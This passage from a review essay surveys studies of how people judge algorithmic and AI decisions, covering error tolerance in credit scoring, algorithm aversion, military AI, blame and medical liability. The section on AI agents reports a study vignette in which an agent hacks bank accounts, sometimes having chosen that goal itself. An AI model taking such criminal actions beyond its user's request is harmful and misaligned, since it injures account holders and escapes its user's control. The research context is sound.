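| Credit scoring | 14 | 14 |

Respondents in the study by Rebitschek and colleagues expected human experts to make about as many errors as algorithms, and they did not hold the two to consistently different standards. If they meant their limits on acceptable errors literally, they would have to reject both the personnel manager and the program for selecting job applicants. These answers cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that the public will accept algorithms only if they are very accurate.

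The limits probably reflect what people would like more than the point at which they would refuse to use a system. Respondents could choose fewer errors without giving anything up, whereas a real improvement might take money, time or more personal data. In Bansak and Paulson's experiment, even the lowest error rate offered for court decisions was 10%, and respondents still had to choose a decision-maker.

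Respondents did judge algorithms and experts differently in a few ways. They expected a program to overlook 4.6 fewer suitable applicants in every 100 than a personnel manager would. People over 29 accepted one or two more errors per 100 from humans than from algorithms, while younger people accepted about four more per 100 from algorithms than from humans. The leniency of young Germans in this survey may not extend to other countries, uses or years, since Pew's youngest respondents were the least comfortable with AI in their own healthcare in 2026.

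Many respondents also overestimated how accurate the algorithms were. On a common measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, independent researchers put COMPAS, an American program for predicting reoffending, at 0.68. Respondents' guesses implied 0.75 on average, and 61% of respondents overestimated the program's accuracy by a clear margin. For credit scoring, the average guess implied 0.80, close to the 0.81 SCHUFA itself reports. About 46% of respondents overestimated SCHUFA's accuracy and 33% underestimated it.

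The comparison may make respondents look better informed than they were. The accuracy measure summarises a system's performance across every cut-off, but respondents guessed the error rates at only one. For a system that scores 0.81, the average of the two error rates is normally at least 19% at any single cut-off, and often higher.

### Twenty defaulters and 58 false alarms

A system with an error rate of a few per cent can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Rebitschek and colleagues showed this by applying respondents' answers about SCHUFA to a realistic population. About 2.1% of people default within a year, so a group of 1,000 contains 21 defaulters and 979 others. On average, respondents required SCHUFA to catch 20 of the 21 defaulters and accepted false alarms about 58 of the 979 others. At those rates, SCHUFA would flag 78 people, of whom only 20 (26%) would default.

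Yet Rebitschek and colleagues report that, on average, respondents required 63% of flagged people to be real defaulters. Both figures are correct. They got 63% by calculating the percentage for each respondent and then averaging those percentages.

Two imaginary respondents show why this makes such a difference. Both want SCHUFA to catch 20 defaulters. Anna accepts no false alarms, so 100% of the people flagged under her standard would default. Ben accepts 116 false alarms, so 20 of the 136 people flagged under his standard would default, or 15%. On average, they accept 58 false alarms, and the average of their percentages is 57%. But of the 156 people flagged under the two standards combined, 40 would default, which is 26% again.

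Anna raises the average so much because the first few false alarms have the largest effect on the percentage. The table shows the results for respondents who all want to catch 20 of the 21 defaulters.

| False alarms accepted per 100 non-defaulters | False alarms among 979 people | Share of flagged people who default |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 67% |
| 2 | 20 | 51% |
| 5 | 49 | 29% |
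| 10 | 98 | 17% |
| 20 | 196 | 9% |

The 63% average therefore suggests that many respondents would accept almost no false alarms, while others would accept a lot. Neither the 63% nor the 26% describes a typical respondent well.

Respondents did not choose either percentage. The interviewers asked about 100 insolvent people and 100 solvent people, which makes the two groups sound equally large. If they were, 94% of flagged people would be insolvent at the same error rates. Someone who accepted six false alarms per 100 may not have realized that most of the people SCHUFA flagged would be reliable.

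The rarity of default also explains most of the contrast with reoffending, for which respondents required an average of 91% of flagged offenders to be real reoffenders. About 31% of offenders reoffend, so a program has far more real cases to find than among borrowers. At the error rates respondents accepted for credit, 88% of flagged offenders would be real reoffenders, so respondents were not much stricter about offenders than about borrowers.

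### Who bears the cost of each error

A lender using the system respondents described would refuse 58 reliable people to avoid 20 defaults, or about three for each default. This may save the lender money, because one unpaid loan can cost more than the profit on three repaid ones, but the 58 people refused get nothing in return.

Rebitschek and colleagues compare what different groups want from the system. Lenders and landlords want it to miss as few defaulters as possible, and reliable customers want it to raise no false alarms. Customers who are likely to default may want the system to miss them, though this may change when the debt falls due. The conflict is sharper in decisions about early release, where a missed reoffender can harm a new victim and a false alarm can keep someone in prison who would not have reoffended.

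The terms "false positive" and "false negative" don't show who is harmed. When a program looks for suitable job applicants, a false positive is an unsuitable applicant who gets through, which benefits the applicant and harms the employer. With a false negative, a good applicant misses out on the job, and the employer may never find out.

In credit scoring, respondents accepted slightly more false positives than false negatives, a difference of about one error per 100. This is odd, because about 98% of people don't default, so the only mistake SCHUFA can make about them is a false positive. Rebitschek and colleagues suggest that people worry more about harm to the economy than about harm to themselves. The wording of the question may also have led respondents to take the lender's side, since it described SCHUFA as helping businesses and landlords.

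Some personal circumstances affected people's answers in ways that fit self-interest. People who had been unemployed in the past ten years were more willing to let a program pass unsuitable applicants, and older people were less willing to let it overlook suitable ones. People with higher household incomes accepted fewer errors of both kinds in credit scoring. They also accepted fewer missed reoffenders, as did women.

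These links were weak. The strongest, for unemployment and for age in hiring, had standardised coefficients of 0.15 and −0.15, where 1 would mean that acceptance rose in step with the characteristic. Neither link appeared when respondents answered about a human personnel manager, although an unsuitable applicant benefits just as much from a human's mistake. Rebitschek and colleagues could not explain this difference. They tested many combinations of characteristics, tasks and errors, so some of the weaker links may be due to chance.

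### Watching a machine get it wrong

The German respondents were guessing about errors they had not seen. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people see the errors first. In the first of five experiments, 361 participants read the applications of former business students and predicted how each student had ranked among classmates. One group made 15 practice predictions and then saw the right answers. A second group saw a statistical model's predictions instead, a third did both, and a fourth had no practice.

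Participants then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. They earned $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the student's true rank. The model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. But participants who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own predictions.

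Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, although people's errors in this task were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of the participants who practised alongside the model saw it do better than the human. These participants were still less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, though the difference could have been due to chance in one of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

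Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. In the fifth experiment, participants chose between the model and another participant, so their own ability was not at issue. Seeing the model err still made them less willing to choose it, though they did seem more willing to choose the model over a stranger than over themselves.

Participants' confidence ratings suggest a double standard for the model's errors and their own. In the first experiment, people who had not seen the model's predictions rated their confidence in it at about 3.1 out of 5, while those who had seen them rated it at about 2.6. Participants' confidence in their own predictions hardly depended on whether they had seen their own results, even though their errors were larger than the model's. Most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

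High expectations may be part of the reason. In the largest experiment, participants who had seen no predictions expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 17. The model actually got six right and the participants two, so the model fell short of expectations by 24 states and the participants by 15. If people's expectations of machines are as unrealistic outside the laboratory, a good system could lose their trust by making an ordinary number of mistakes.

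However, most participants in that experiment who thought the model more likely than themselves to give a perfect answer still bet on it after seeing it perform. The share was 55%, compared with 63% among those who had not seen it perform, so algorithm aversion in this group amounted to a drop of eight percentage points.

All these participants were users choosing whether the model or a human would make one or more predictions alone, which is a choice about automation rather than advice. They also received feedback that few people get in real life. A loan applicant, for example, sees only the decision on her own application, not how the bank's software did on the previous 15 cases. If the software wrongly refuses her, she has no record of its successes to weigh against that error.

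### The attraction of a perfect answer

People may also prefer human judgement because it seems to offer a better chance of being exactly right. Dietvorst and Bharti's *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020) reports nine experiments with 4,820 participants. The more unpredictable the task, the less willing people were to use even the best possible algorithm. Dietvorst and Bharti attribute this to diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning each further unit of error bothers people less than the one before.

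Suppose one forecaster is always wrong by 4 degrees, while another is exactly right half the time and wrong by 10 degrees the other half. The first has the smaller average error, 4 degrees compared with 5. But if people's annoyance is proportional to the square root of the error, the first forecaster has an average annoyance score of 2 and the second only about 1.6, so people would prefer the second.

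*What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, an article from Dietvorst's business school, Chicago Booth, reports that when two models did equally well on average, participants preferred the one that was exactly or almost right more often, although it also missed badly more often. In one experiment, they paid extra for the chance of a near-perfect prediction, although this did not increase their expected earnings. When tasks became less predictable, more of them chose their own forecasts over the algorithm's, even if they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions* (2025) reports 16 further studies in which people tended to care more about being right than about how wrong they were when they missed.

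This explanation fits forecasts, which can be slightly or badly wrong, better than it fits yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a bank lends to a reliable borrower. It could still apply to the size of a loan or the length of a prison sentence, and it might help explain why people are wary of algorithms that predict human behaviour. But people may oppose automated parole for many other reasons, and the experiments with forecasts can't show how much this one matters.

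People may also reject an algorithm because they compare it with a target instead of with the human it would replace. In an experiment described by Chicago Booth, participants who learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal kept to human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. The human forecasts would presumably have fallen short too. Like the Germans' limits of 5% to 7%, such a goal can lead people to reject the more accurate option in favor of a less accurate one.

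Chicago Booth warns that people may delay adopting self-driving cars, even if the cars would make roads much safer, because they believe a human driver is more likely to make a perfect decision. If self-driving cars halved the number of road deaths, people who compare them with human drivers would accept them, but people who expect no fatal errors would still reject them. A motorist who considers herself much safer than average could also reasonably reject the car, if she is right about her driving.

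### An adviser who makes one bad recommendation

Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to hand over their predictions completely, but those in Rieger, Roesler and Manzey's *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (2022) kept the final decision. They assessed ten loan applications with advice from an AI that learned from data, a conventional decision support system with fixed rules, or an experienced human colleague. The researchers told everyone that their adviser was more than 90% reliable. Half the participants received only good advice. For the other half, the seventh recommendation was to give a full loan to someone with no job and large debts.

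Participants who received the bad recommendation rated their adviser slightly less reliable, at 83% instead of 86%, and followed the advice less closely. The error did not damage the machines' reputation more than the human's. Participants trusted the human more throughout, at 85 out of 100, compared with 78 for the decision support system and 76 for the AI.

The results may differ from Dietvorst and colleagues' because people forgive a machine more easily when they can overrule it. But the experiments also differ in other ways. Rieger's participants saw one glaring mistake among nine good recommendations, whereas Dietvorst's saw a model that was nearly always slightly wrong. Rieger and colleagues also described the human as an experienced colleague, and they excluded 19 participants who had copied the bad recommendation exactly, so the remaining 281 were less likely to have missed the error.

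The researchers then asked participants how willing they would be to let the same kind of adviser assess them, with nobody else involved. The preference reversed, with willingness on a scale from 1 to 7 averaging 3.9 for the decision support system, 3.7 for the AI and 2.8 for the human. Rieger and colleagues suggest that people value expertise in a colleague but impartiality in someone who judges them.

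This result conflicts with much of the evidence on decision subjects, including Longoni and colleagues' finding that patients resist an AI provider. It is less favourable to automation than it looks, because all three averages were below the midpoint of 4. Participants were reluctant to let any adviser decide about them alone, and most reluctant when the adviser was a single colleague. They might have accepted a colleague who had to consult a system, but the question did not offer that option.

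Rieger and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated X-rays and with containers at a chemical plant. The advice was equally good in all three tasks, but participants thought it more reliable for loans (85%) than for X-rays (77%) or chemicals (75%). The bad recommendation also reduced trust more in the X-ray and chemical tasks. The researchers think the higher risk to health and safety is a likely reason. However, participants judged loans from a written description, and X-rays and chemicals from the proportion of bright or orange dots in a picture, so they may have doubted the advice in those two tasks because the pictures were harder to judge.

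### Machines that advise soldiers and machines that kill

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) examined how people judge AI in war, where the stakes are highest. Early in 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three of the six involved lethal force. Both the lethal and the non-lethal uses ranged from supplying information to taking action. The averages in the table give every country equal weight.

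| Use of AI | Lethal force | What the AI does | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | No | Informs | 5.27 | Finland, 5.04 | China, 5.50 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | No | Recommends | 5.15 | UK, 4.94 | China, 5.47 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | Acts | 5.10 | UK, 4.71 | China, 5.52 |
| Identify possible targets for air strikes | Yes | Informs | 5.05 | UK, 4.67 | China, 5.41 |
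| Suggest attack options during combat | Yes | Recommends | 4.92 | UK, 4.45 | China, 5.40 |
| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | Yes | Acts | 4.51 | UK, 3.89 | Taiwan, 5.06 |

Stakes and automation seem to matter most in combination. When the AI did not use lethal force, respondents rated a system that acts almost as highly as one that only recommends. When it did, they rated the system that acts about 0.4 points lower. An AI that destroys enemy units by itself was the least popular use in every country, though only British respondents rated it below the scale's midpoint of 4.

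But the six uses differ in more than the AI's role, since jamming a radio and recommending an evacuation route are different tasks. Only the description of destroying enemy units rules out human intervention, so respondents could imagine an operator supervising the jamming drones. Some of the fall in support may be a reaction to the explicit mention that no human would intervene. However, the system described is defensive, and support might have been even lower for an autonomous weapon that hunted people down.

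People in the same survey endorsed a principle but applied it loosely. Across the nine countries, average agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control was 6.0 out of 7. In Germany it was 6.2, yet Germans rated the appropriateness of the system that destroys enemy units at 4.2 on average, which is slightly favourable. Some may have pictured it shooting down unmanned drones. Others may agree with the principle in general but not when they imagine an enemy attacking.

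Jungherr and colleagues found that people who objected in principle to lethal autonomy were no less supportive of military AI overall, although they gave the fully autonomous weapon lower ratings. Support depended much more on whether people thought AI was good for society. It was also higher among people more willing to use military force. Respondents who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought their country needed such a powerful technology.

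The averages probably overstate support. About one respondent in eight rated none of the six uses, in most cases because they felt unable to judge. These people tended to object more strongly to lethal autonomy and to see fewer benefits in AI.

### More serious consequences for the same task

Comparisons between tasks can't isolate the effect of stakes. Pew's respondents were warier of AI that decides insurance claims than of AI that translates, and German participants in Kern and colleagues' experiment minded automation more in hiring and parole than in lending. In each case, the tasks differed in type as well as in stakes. A better test keeps the task the same and changes how much harm a mistake would cause.

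Ploug and colleagues' Danish experiment varied the severity of the disease for which a hospital would use AI, and some of the diseases were very severe. Severity influenced people's choices less than any other feature, so they were not much more reluctant to use AI when the disease was worse. The weights don't show whether people cared more about keeping a doctor in charge when the disease was severe. That would require comparing the weight they gave to responsibility for mild and severe diseases.

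The robot court experiments compared humans with machines at different stakes. The advantage of a human judge was not significantly larger for a manslaughter sentence than for a camera refund. The tasks differ, but in both an official hears a case and rules on it. If people wanted a human mainly because the consequences were serious, the advantage should have been much larger for the sentence.

Stakes also depend on whether someone can correct a mistake. Horvath and colleagues' permit experiment varied the right to appeal while keeping the task the same. Respondents valued that right, but no more for work visas than for parking permits, even though a wrongly refused visa could leave someone without a job. They did care somewhat more about accuracy for visas.

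## Who do people blame when a decision goes wrong?

Suppose a court refuses bail to a man who would have stayed out of trouble, and he spends four months in jail awaiting trial. The court's software might have refused bail by itself, or it might have recommended refusal and a judge agreed. Asking who is responsible could mean asking who caused the harm, who is to blame or who is liable, and the answers can differ.

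An action causes harm if it helps to bring the harm about. The software's decision causes the harm in the first version, while the recommendation and the judge's decision both cause it in the second. Blaming someone means also judging that they acted wrongly. A judge who skimmed the file deserves more blame than one who read it carefully and still made a mistake, although both put the man in jail. Liability is a legal duty to make up for the harm, usually with money. Someone can be liable without being to blame, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's mistake. Software can't pay because it owns nothing.

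### Blame for bail decisions

In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) asked Americans about real Florida defendants whom the COMPAS program had scored. In one experiment (200 participants), an AI program or a human adviser advised a judge, who always followed the advice. In the other (194 participants), an AI program or a human judge made the decision. Each participant read eight cases, half involving AI, and rated statements about the adviser or decision-maker from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

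The table shows how many points more responsibility participants gave the human than the AI. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Statement | Advisers | Decision-makers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Has the authority to do the job | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Has the skills to do it | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Has the task of doing it | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Should make sure it is done | 0.28 | 0.21 |
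| Should justify the advice or decision | 0.17 | −0.02* |
| Caused the outcome | 0.12* | 0.09* |
| Deserves blame | 0.11* | 0.03* |
| Deserves praise | 0.13* | 0.46 |
| Should compensate those harmed | 0.12* | −0.05* |

Participants thought the human was more in charge than the AI but no more to blame, both as adviser and as decision-maker. The role seems to have mattered mainly for praise, with human decision-makers receiving more than AI ones, and slightly for the duty to give reasons. Lima and colleagues did not test whether these gaps between humans and AI differed by role.

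Participants agreed less with the statements about blame and compensation than with any others. Lima and colleagues suggest that Americans may not expect compensation because many states pay nothing to people who were wrongly convicted. Participants also blamed a decision-maker about 1.1 points less for refusing bail than for granting it. But some of the defendants refused bail did go on to reoffend, so this doesn't show that participants would see little to blame in the wrongful refusal of our imaginary defendant.

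Participants in the experiments didn't rate the judge who took the advice, so the results can't show whether people blame someone less for following a recommendation. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) had 300 participants aged 18 to 35 read about a legal decision that gave too little weight to mitigating information. Participants rated the responsibility of both the human reviewer and the AI from 1 to 7.

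| What the AI did | Human reviewer | AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Found and organised documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Made a recommendation that the reviewer could check and revise | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis, while the reviewer mainly checked for procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

Participants held the reviewer less responsible when the AI did more, but the AI's responsibility rating rose by more than the reviewer's fell, so they were not just dividing a fixed amount of responsibility between the two. A human confirmed the decision in every version, so the experiment did not test automated decisions. The ratings also combined blame with legal responsibility and the duty to prevent errors, so it is unclear which of these changed. The AI's contribution and the reviewer's power to correct it changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

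### The developer, the organisation and the machine

The man in jail could also blame the company that wrote the software or the court that chose to use it. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) asked 1,153 Americans in three experiments about blaming the developers and users of an AI system. The system either rejected a job applicant called Taylor or classed Taylor as a non-urgent hospital patient. In the hospital case, Taylor waited eight hours and then either received medicine or died. The system gave no reason, an ordinary reason such as lack of experience, or a discriminatory reason such as Taylor being a woman.

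An ordinary explanation of a system's decision barely changed how much participants blamed anyone, even though explanations are supposed to make it easier to hold people accountable for what a system does. A discriminatory explanation increased blame mostly for the developer, while a patient's death increased it mostly for the hospital. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame whoever seems to control what went wrong. The developer can influence the system's reasons, and the hospital decides where to use the system.

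How much participants blamed the AI itself depended on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine. Whether the case involved discrimination or death made little difference. Lima and colleagues analysed written explanations from 993 people. Of these, 417 pointed to the machine's part in the decision and tended to blame it heavily, while 174 rejected blaming software and gave it almost no blame. This link is less informative than it looks, because participants were explaining ratings they had just given, and someone who had given the AI a zero would naturally write that a computer can't be blamed.

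Participants who blamed the AI did not blame its developer less, but this may depend on how researchers ask about blame. Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* studied how seeing AI as having a humanlike mind affects blame. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, seeing AI this way reduced blame for the company when participants had to divide the blame between those involved, but not when they rated each one separately. A company could therefore benefit from a humanlike product if a jury had to split the blame, but not if jurors were asked only about the company.

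### AI agents that act for a user

An AI agent carries out tasks on its user's behalf, often choosing the steps itself. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American participants about an agent that hacked into bank accounts, and varied how much of the plan came from the user. Just over 50 people read each version. The table shows the average blame they assigned, from 0 to 100.

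| What the user asked for | User | AI agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Make money | 50 | 74 |
| Neither, because the agent chose the goal itself | 49 | 73 |

People shifted much of the blame to the agent once it chose the method, but they shifted no more if it also chose the goal. They still put considerable blame for the crime on the user who had asked only for money.

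Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. When an AI told a human to make money and the human chose to do it by hacking bank accounts, participants gave the human about 94 points of blame and the AI about 25. They blamed the human hacker more than they had blamed the AI for the same choice, whereas participants in the bail experiments blamed humans and AI about equally. People may have been judging the human hacker's intentions, since hacking is a deliberate crime and a bail decision can be an honest mistake.

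In another version, the developer had released the agent without testing its security. Participants judged the agent about as harshly as before, but they put less blame on the user who had asked only for money.

### When the human and the machine both make a mistake

A judge who approves a bad recommendation has failed to correct somebody else's mistake, and the driver of a partly automated car can make the same kind of error. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues described cars that each killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup driver who could step in, and one of the two was human and the other a machine.

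In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup swerved into a pedestrian. Participants put most of the blame on the backup, whether it was the human or the machine. In others, the main driver was about to hit the pedestrian and the backup did nothing. Both had made a mistake, and participants blamed the human more than the machine.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, shows that this happened because the machine received less blame when it shared control with a human. The machine's average rating was 76 when the car drove itself without a backup, but 60 when a human backup also failed to act. These ratings combine judgments of blame and causal responsibility for both the car and its manufacturer. Participants thought the human and the machine were equally competent, so lower expectations of the machine do not seem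 to explain why they blamed it less. The difference between human and machine disappeared in another experiment, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

Liu and Li's participants, by contrast, held the AI more responsible than the reviewer who confirmed its analysis. The reviewer mainly checked procedure, whereas the backup driver's whole job was to notice danger and step in. People may blame a human for failing to catch an error only if catching it was clearly part of the job. But the results could also differ because a car, unlike an adviser, acts unless somebody stops it.

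### Doctors who follow or reject advice

Courts are starting to face similar questions about doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, cites a report that the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 American adults as potential jurors. Participants read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer with advice from an AI system. The system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or an unusually high one. The doctor either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the treatment always harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests a lower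 risk of liability.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. It included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. The table gives average ratings and the years they were collected.

| Recommendation and response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
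|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard dose, followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| High dose, followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups thought it more reasonable to follow a recommendation of the standard dose than to reject it. When the AI recommended the high dose, Americans in 2020 slightly favoured the doctor who followed it, but the later samples showed no clear difference.

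Doctors scored higher when the AI had recommended the dose they gave. In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not. This difference of 1.22 points was the same for the high dose. By 2023, it had fallen to 0.42 points for both doses among Americans. People may have become less impressed by medical AI, but the two surveys also worded the question differently and excluded many participants who failed checks.

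The protection may partly come from hindsight. When a doctor rejected the advice and harmed the patient, the advice had turned out to be right, which makes rejecting it look worse than it did at the time. The experiments also didn't test a doctor working without AI or an AI treating patients alone. They therefore show how doctors should respond to AI advice if they want to avoid liability, but not whether using an advisory tool raises or lowers their risk.

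Jurors also seem to judge a doctor's answer by comparing it with the AI's. Medicine@Brown (2025) describes an experiment in which mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The radiologist's defence was weaker if an AI system had found the bleed. If the AI had missed it too, half the jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did when they were told how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong.

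### Do people want a human so that someone is responsible?

A common explanation for why people prefer human decisions is that they want somebody to answer for mistakes. Several results are consistent with this. The Danish patients in Ploug and colleagues' experiment cared most about the doctor having final responsibility. In the 2023 experiments by Lima and colleagues, participants thought the developer and the organisation had a greater duty than the AI to make sure the AI's decisions were correct, and some wrote that humans should still review them.

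The same experiments also give evidence against the explanation. Participants put a lot of blame on the developer and the organisation for what happened to Taylor, although no person had decided the case. If they thought that an automated decision left nobody to blame, they should have had trouble blaming anyone. People may still want an individual to answer for the decision, since a company can't feel ashamed or explain itself to the patient's family. None of the experiments tested this.

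None of these studies directly measured whether people want a human decision-maker so that they have someone to hold responsible. Danish respondents' preference for a doctor with final responsibility comes closest, but the wording did not separate being accountable for the decision from making it.

Researchers have paid more attention to the opposite motive, the wish to avoid responsibility by delegating a decision. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) describes this as an established reason for delegating to other people, but notes a lack of evidence about delegating to machines. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, a 2025 study, participants in games with real consequences let an AI make at least a fifth of their decisions. Some may have wanted to avoid blame for selfish choices, but delegating also saved them from writing a justification. We can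 learn little from such users about people who are subject to a decision and want somebody to blame for it.

A direct test would keep the software and its accuracy the same and vary who is accountable for its mistakes. If people were happier with automated bail decisions when a named official had to explain every error and the court had to pay compensation, accountability would be part of what they wanted from a human judge.

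Putting a human in charge might lead people to blame the wrong person. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found that people blame a human more for an AI's mistake if the human could in theory have taken control (*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*). Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues found that people blame drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided (*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, 2022). A driver may have to take over immediately when the automation fails, after a long stretch with little to do.

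People make some allowance for a lack of control. They held Liu and Li's reviewer less responsible when the job was mainly to check procedure, but the reviewer's rating of 3.87 was still close to the middle of the scale. Legal standards may be stricter. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts consider a professional responsible for the final decision when AI only assists.

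A judge with two minutes for each file could therefore take much of the blame for a bad recommendation, and the company that wrote the software might receive less than if the software had made the decision alone. Blaming the judge might satisfy a defendant who wants an apology from a person, but it would do little for one who wants the court to stop making the same mistake, because it doesn't fix the software.

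## Do people act on these attitudes, and does the human check work?

People who tell a pollster they want a human to make the final decision lose nothing by saying so. When their own earnings depend on the choice, many pick the algorithm, although they still like being able to change its answer. They may also expect a human reviewer to catch the software's mistakes, but experiments suggest that reviewers often miss them.

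### Forecasting for money

Chugunova and Sele suggested in their review that people resist algorithms mainly when they have to give up the decision. They tested this in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) with 292 participants in Zurich, most of them students. Participants used nine facts about each of 20 American pupils to predict how the pupil had ranked in a national maths test. They earned up to 15 Swiss francs if a randomly drawn prediction was close to the truth.

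Before each set of five pupils, participants chose whether to receive predictions from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to submit the predictions unchanged, so choosing the model meant full automation. The other group could change each prediction before submitting it.

The group that had to submit the predictions unchanged chose the model 66% of the time, and the group that could change them chose it seven percentage points more often. This supports the idea that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they keep the final say, but the effect was small, and a clear majority chose the model even when they couldn't change its predictions. Some of the difference may also be because participants who could change the predictions had less reason to choose carefully. They got their preferred source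 only 60% of the time, because Sele and Chugunova wanted to see how people used a source they hadn't chosen.

The results look very different from the polls, but the situation was different too. The participants were users, and a bad prediction cost them a few francs but did not affect the pupil. They had been told how accurate each source was, whereas poll respondents had to guess. The human alternative was also an anonymous person recruited online, not the respondent's own doctor.

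The participants were students at a technical university, who may like algorithms more than other people do, but their answers to Sele and Chugunova's general questions were much closer to those of poll respondents. Their average support for using algorithms in important decisions about people was 50 out of 100. Asked how often a human should monitor such algorithms, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they gave an average answer of 75, and over 30% answered 100. A student can, without contradiction, let a model guess a stranger's maths score and object to a model that decides on her own university application.

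### A little control

The Zurich experiment borrowed its task from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), but there the alternative to the model was participants' own forecasts. In the first of three studies, 288 people learned that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to use all of its forecasts unchanged or none of them. If they chose the model, a second group could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. A fourth group saw the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked.

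People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could change its forecasts, even slightly. In the second study, the size of the change they could make made little difference. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily a greater amount. In the third study, participants who could change the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, thought better of the model, and were more likely to use an algorithm again.

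These participants also made more accurate forecasts when they could change the model's forecasts, whereas Sele and Chugunova found that changes reduced accuracy. Both findings can be true because the studies offered different alternatives. People in Zurich received a prediction whatever they chose, so it mattered only whether their changes improved it. In the earlier studies, people who rejected the model had to rely on their own forecasts, which were usually worse.

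Suppose a model's forecasts are wrong by 18 points on average, people's own forecasts by 24, and the model's forecasts by 19 after people have changed them. If half of people accept a model they can't change, the average error across everyone is 21 points. If 80% accept a model they can change, the average error falls to 20, even though the changes make its forecasts slightly worse on average. Limiting the size of the changes reduces this loss of accuracy, and in the third study it led to better forecasts once people had received feedback.

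A bank might win over its loan officers by letting them adjust the software's decisions a little. But this gives control to the officer, not the applicant, who benefits only if the officer uses it well.

### An algorithm that divides the money

In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), participants were subject to a decision with small but real consequences. The participants, nearly all students, worked in pairs and earned tokens by luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros) and talent (solving a puzzle). Another person or an algorithm could then redistribute the tokens between the two. In the main part of the experiment, 192 participants each chose between the person and the algorithm six times before seeing any of the decisions.

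The algorithm imitated the answers of 506 people who had been asked what a fair division would be. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, 76% of those people left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm did the same 76% of the time.

Participants chose the algorithm about 64% of the time. The evidence doesn't suggest that they did so to avoid favouritism. They were no more likely to choose it in sessions where the person dividing the tokens knew which of two paintings each player preferred and could favour players with the same taste.

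After seeing the results, participants rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher than the algorithm's on seven-point scales of fairness and satisfaction, after adjusting for how many tokens they had won or lost. They seem to have preferred the algorithm as a decision-maker but liked its decisions less. The evidence on fairness is weak, though, because the difference was borderline statistically significant. In another analysis, which included participants who had not been allowed to choose, the fairness difference was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

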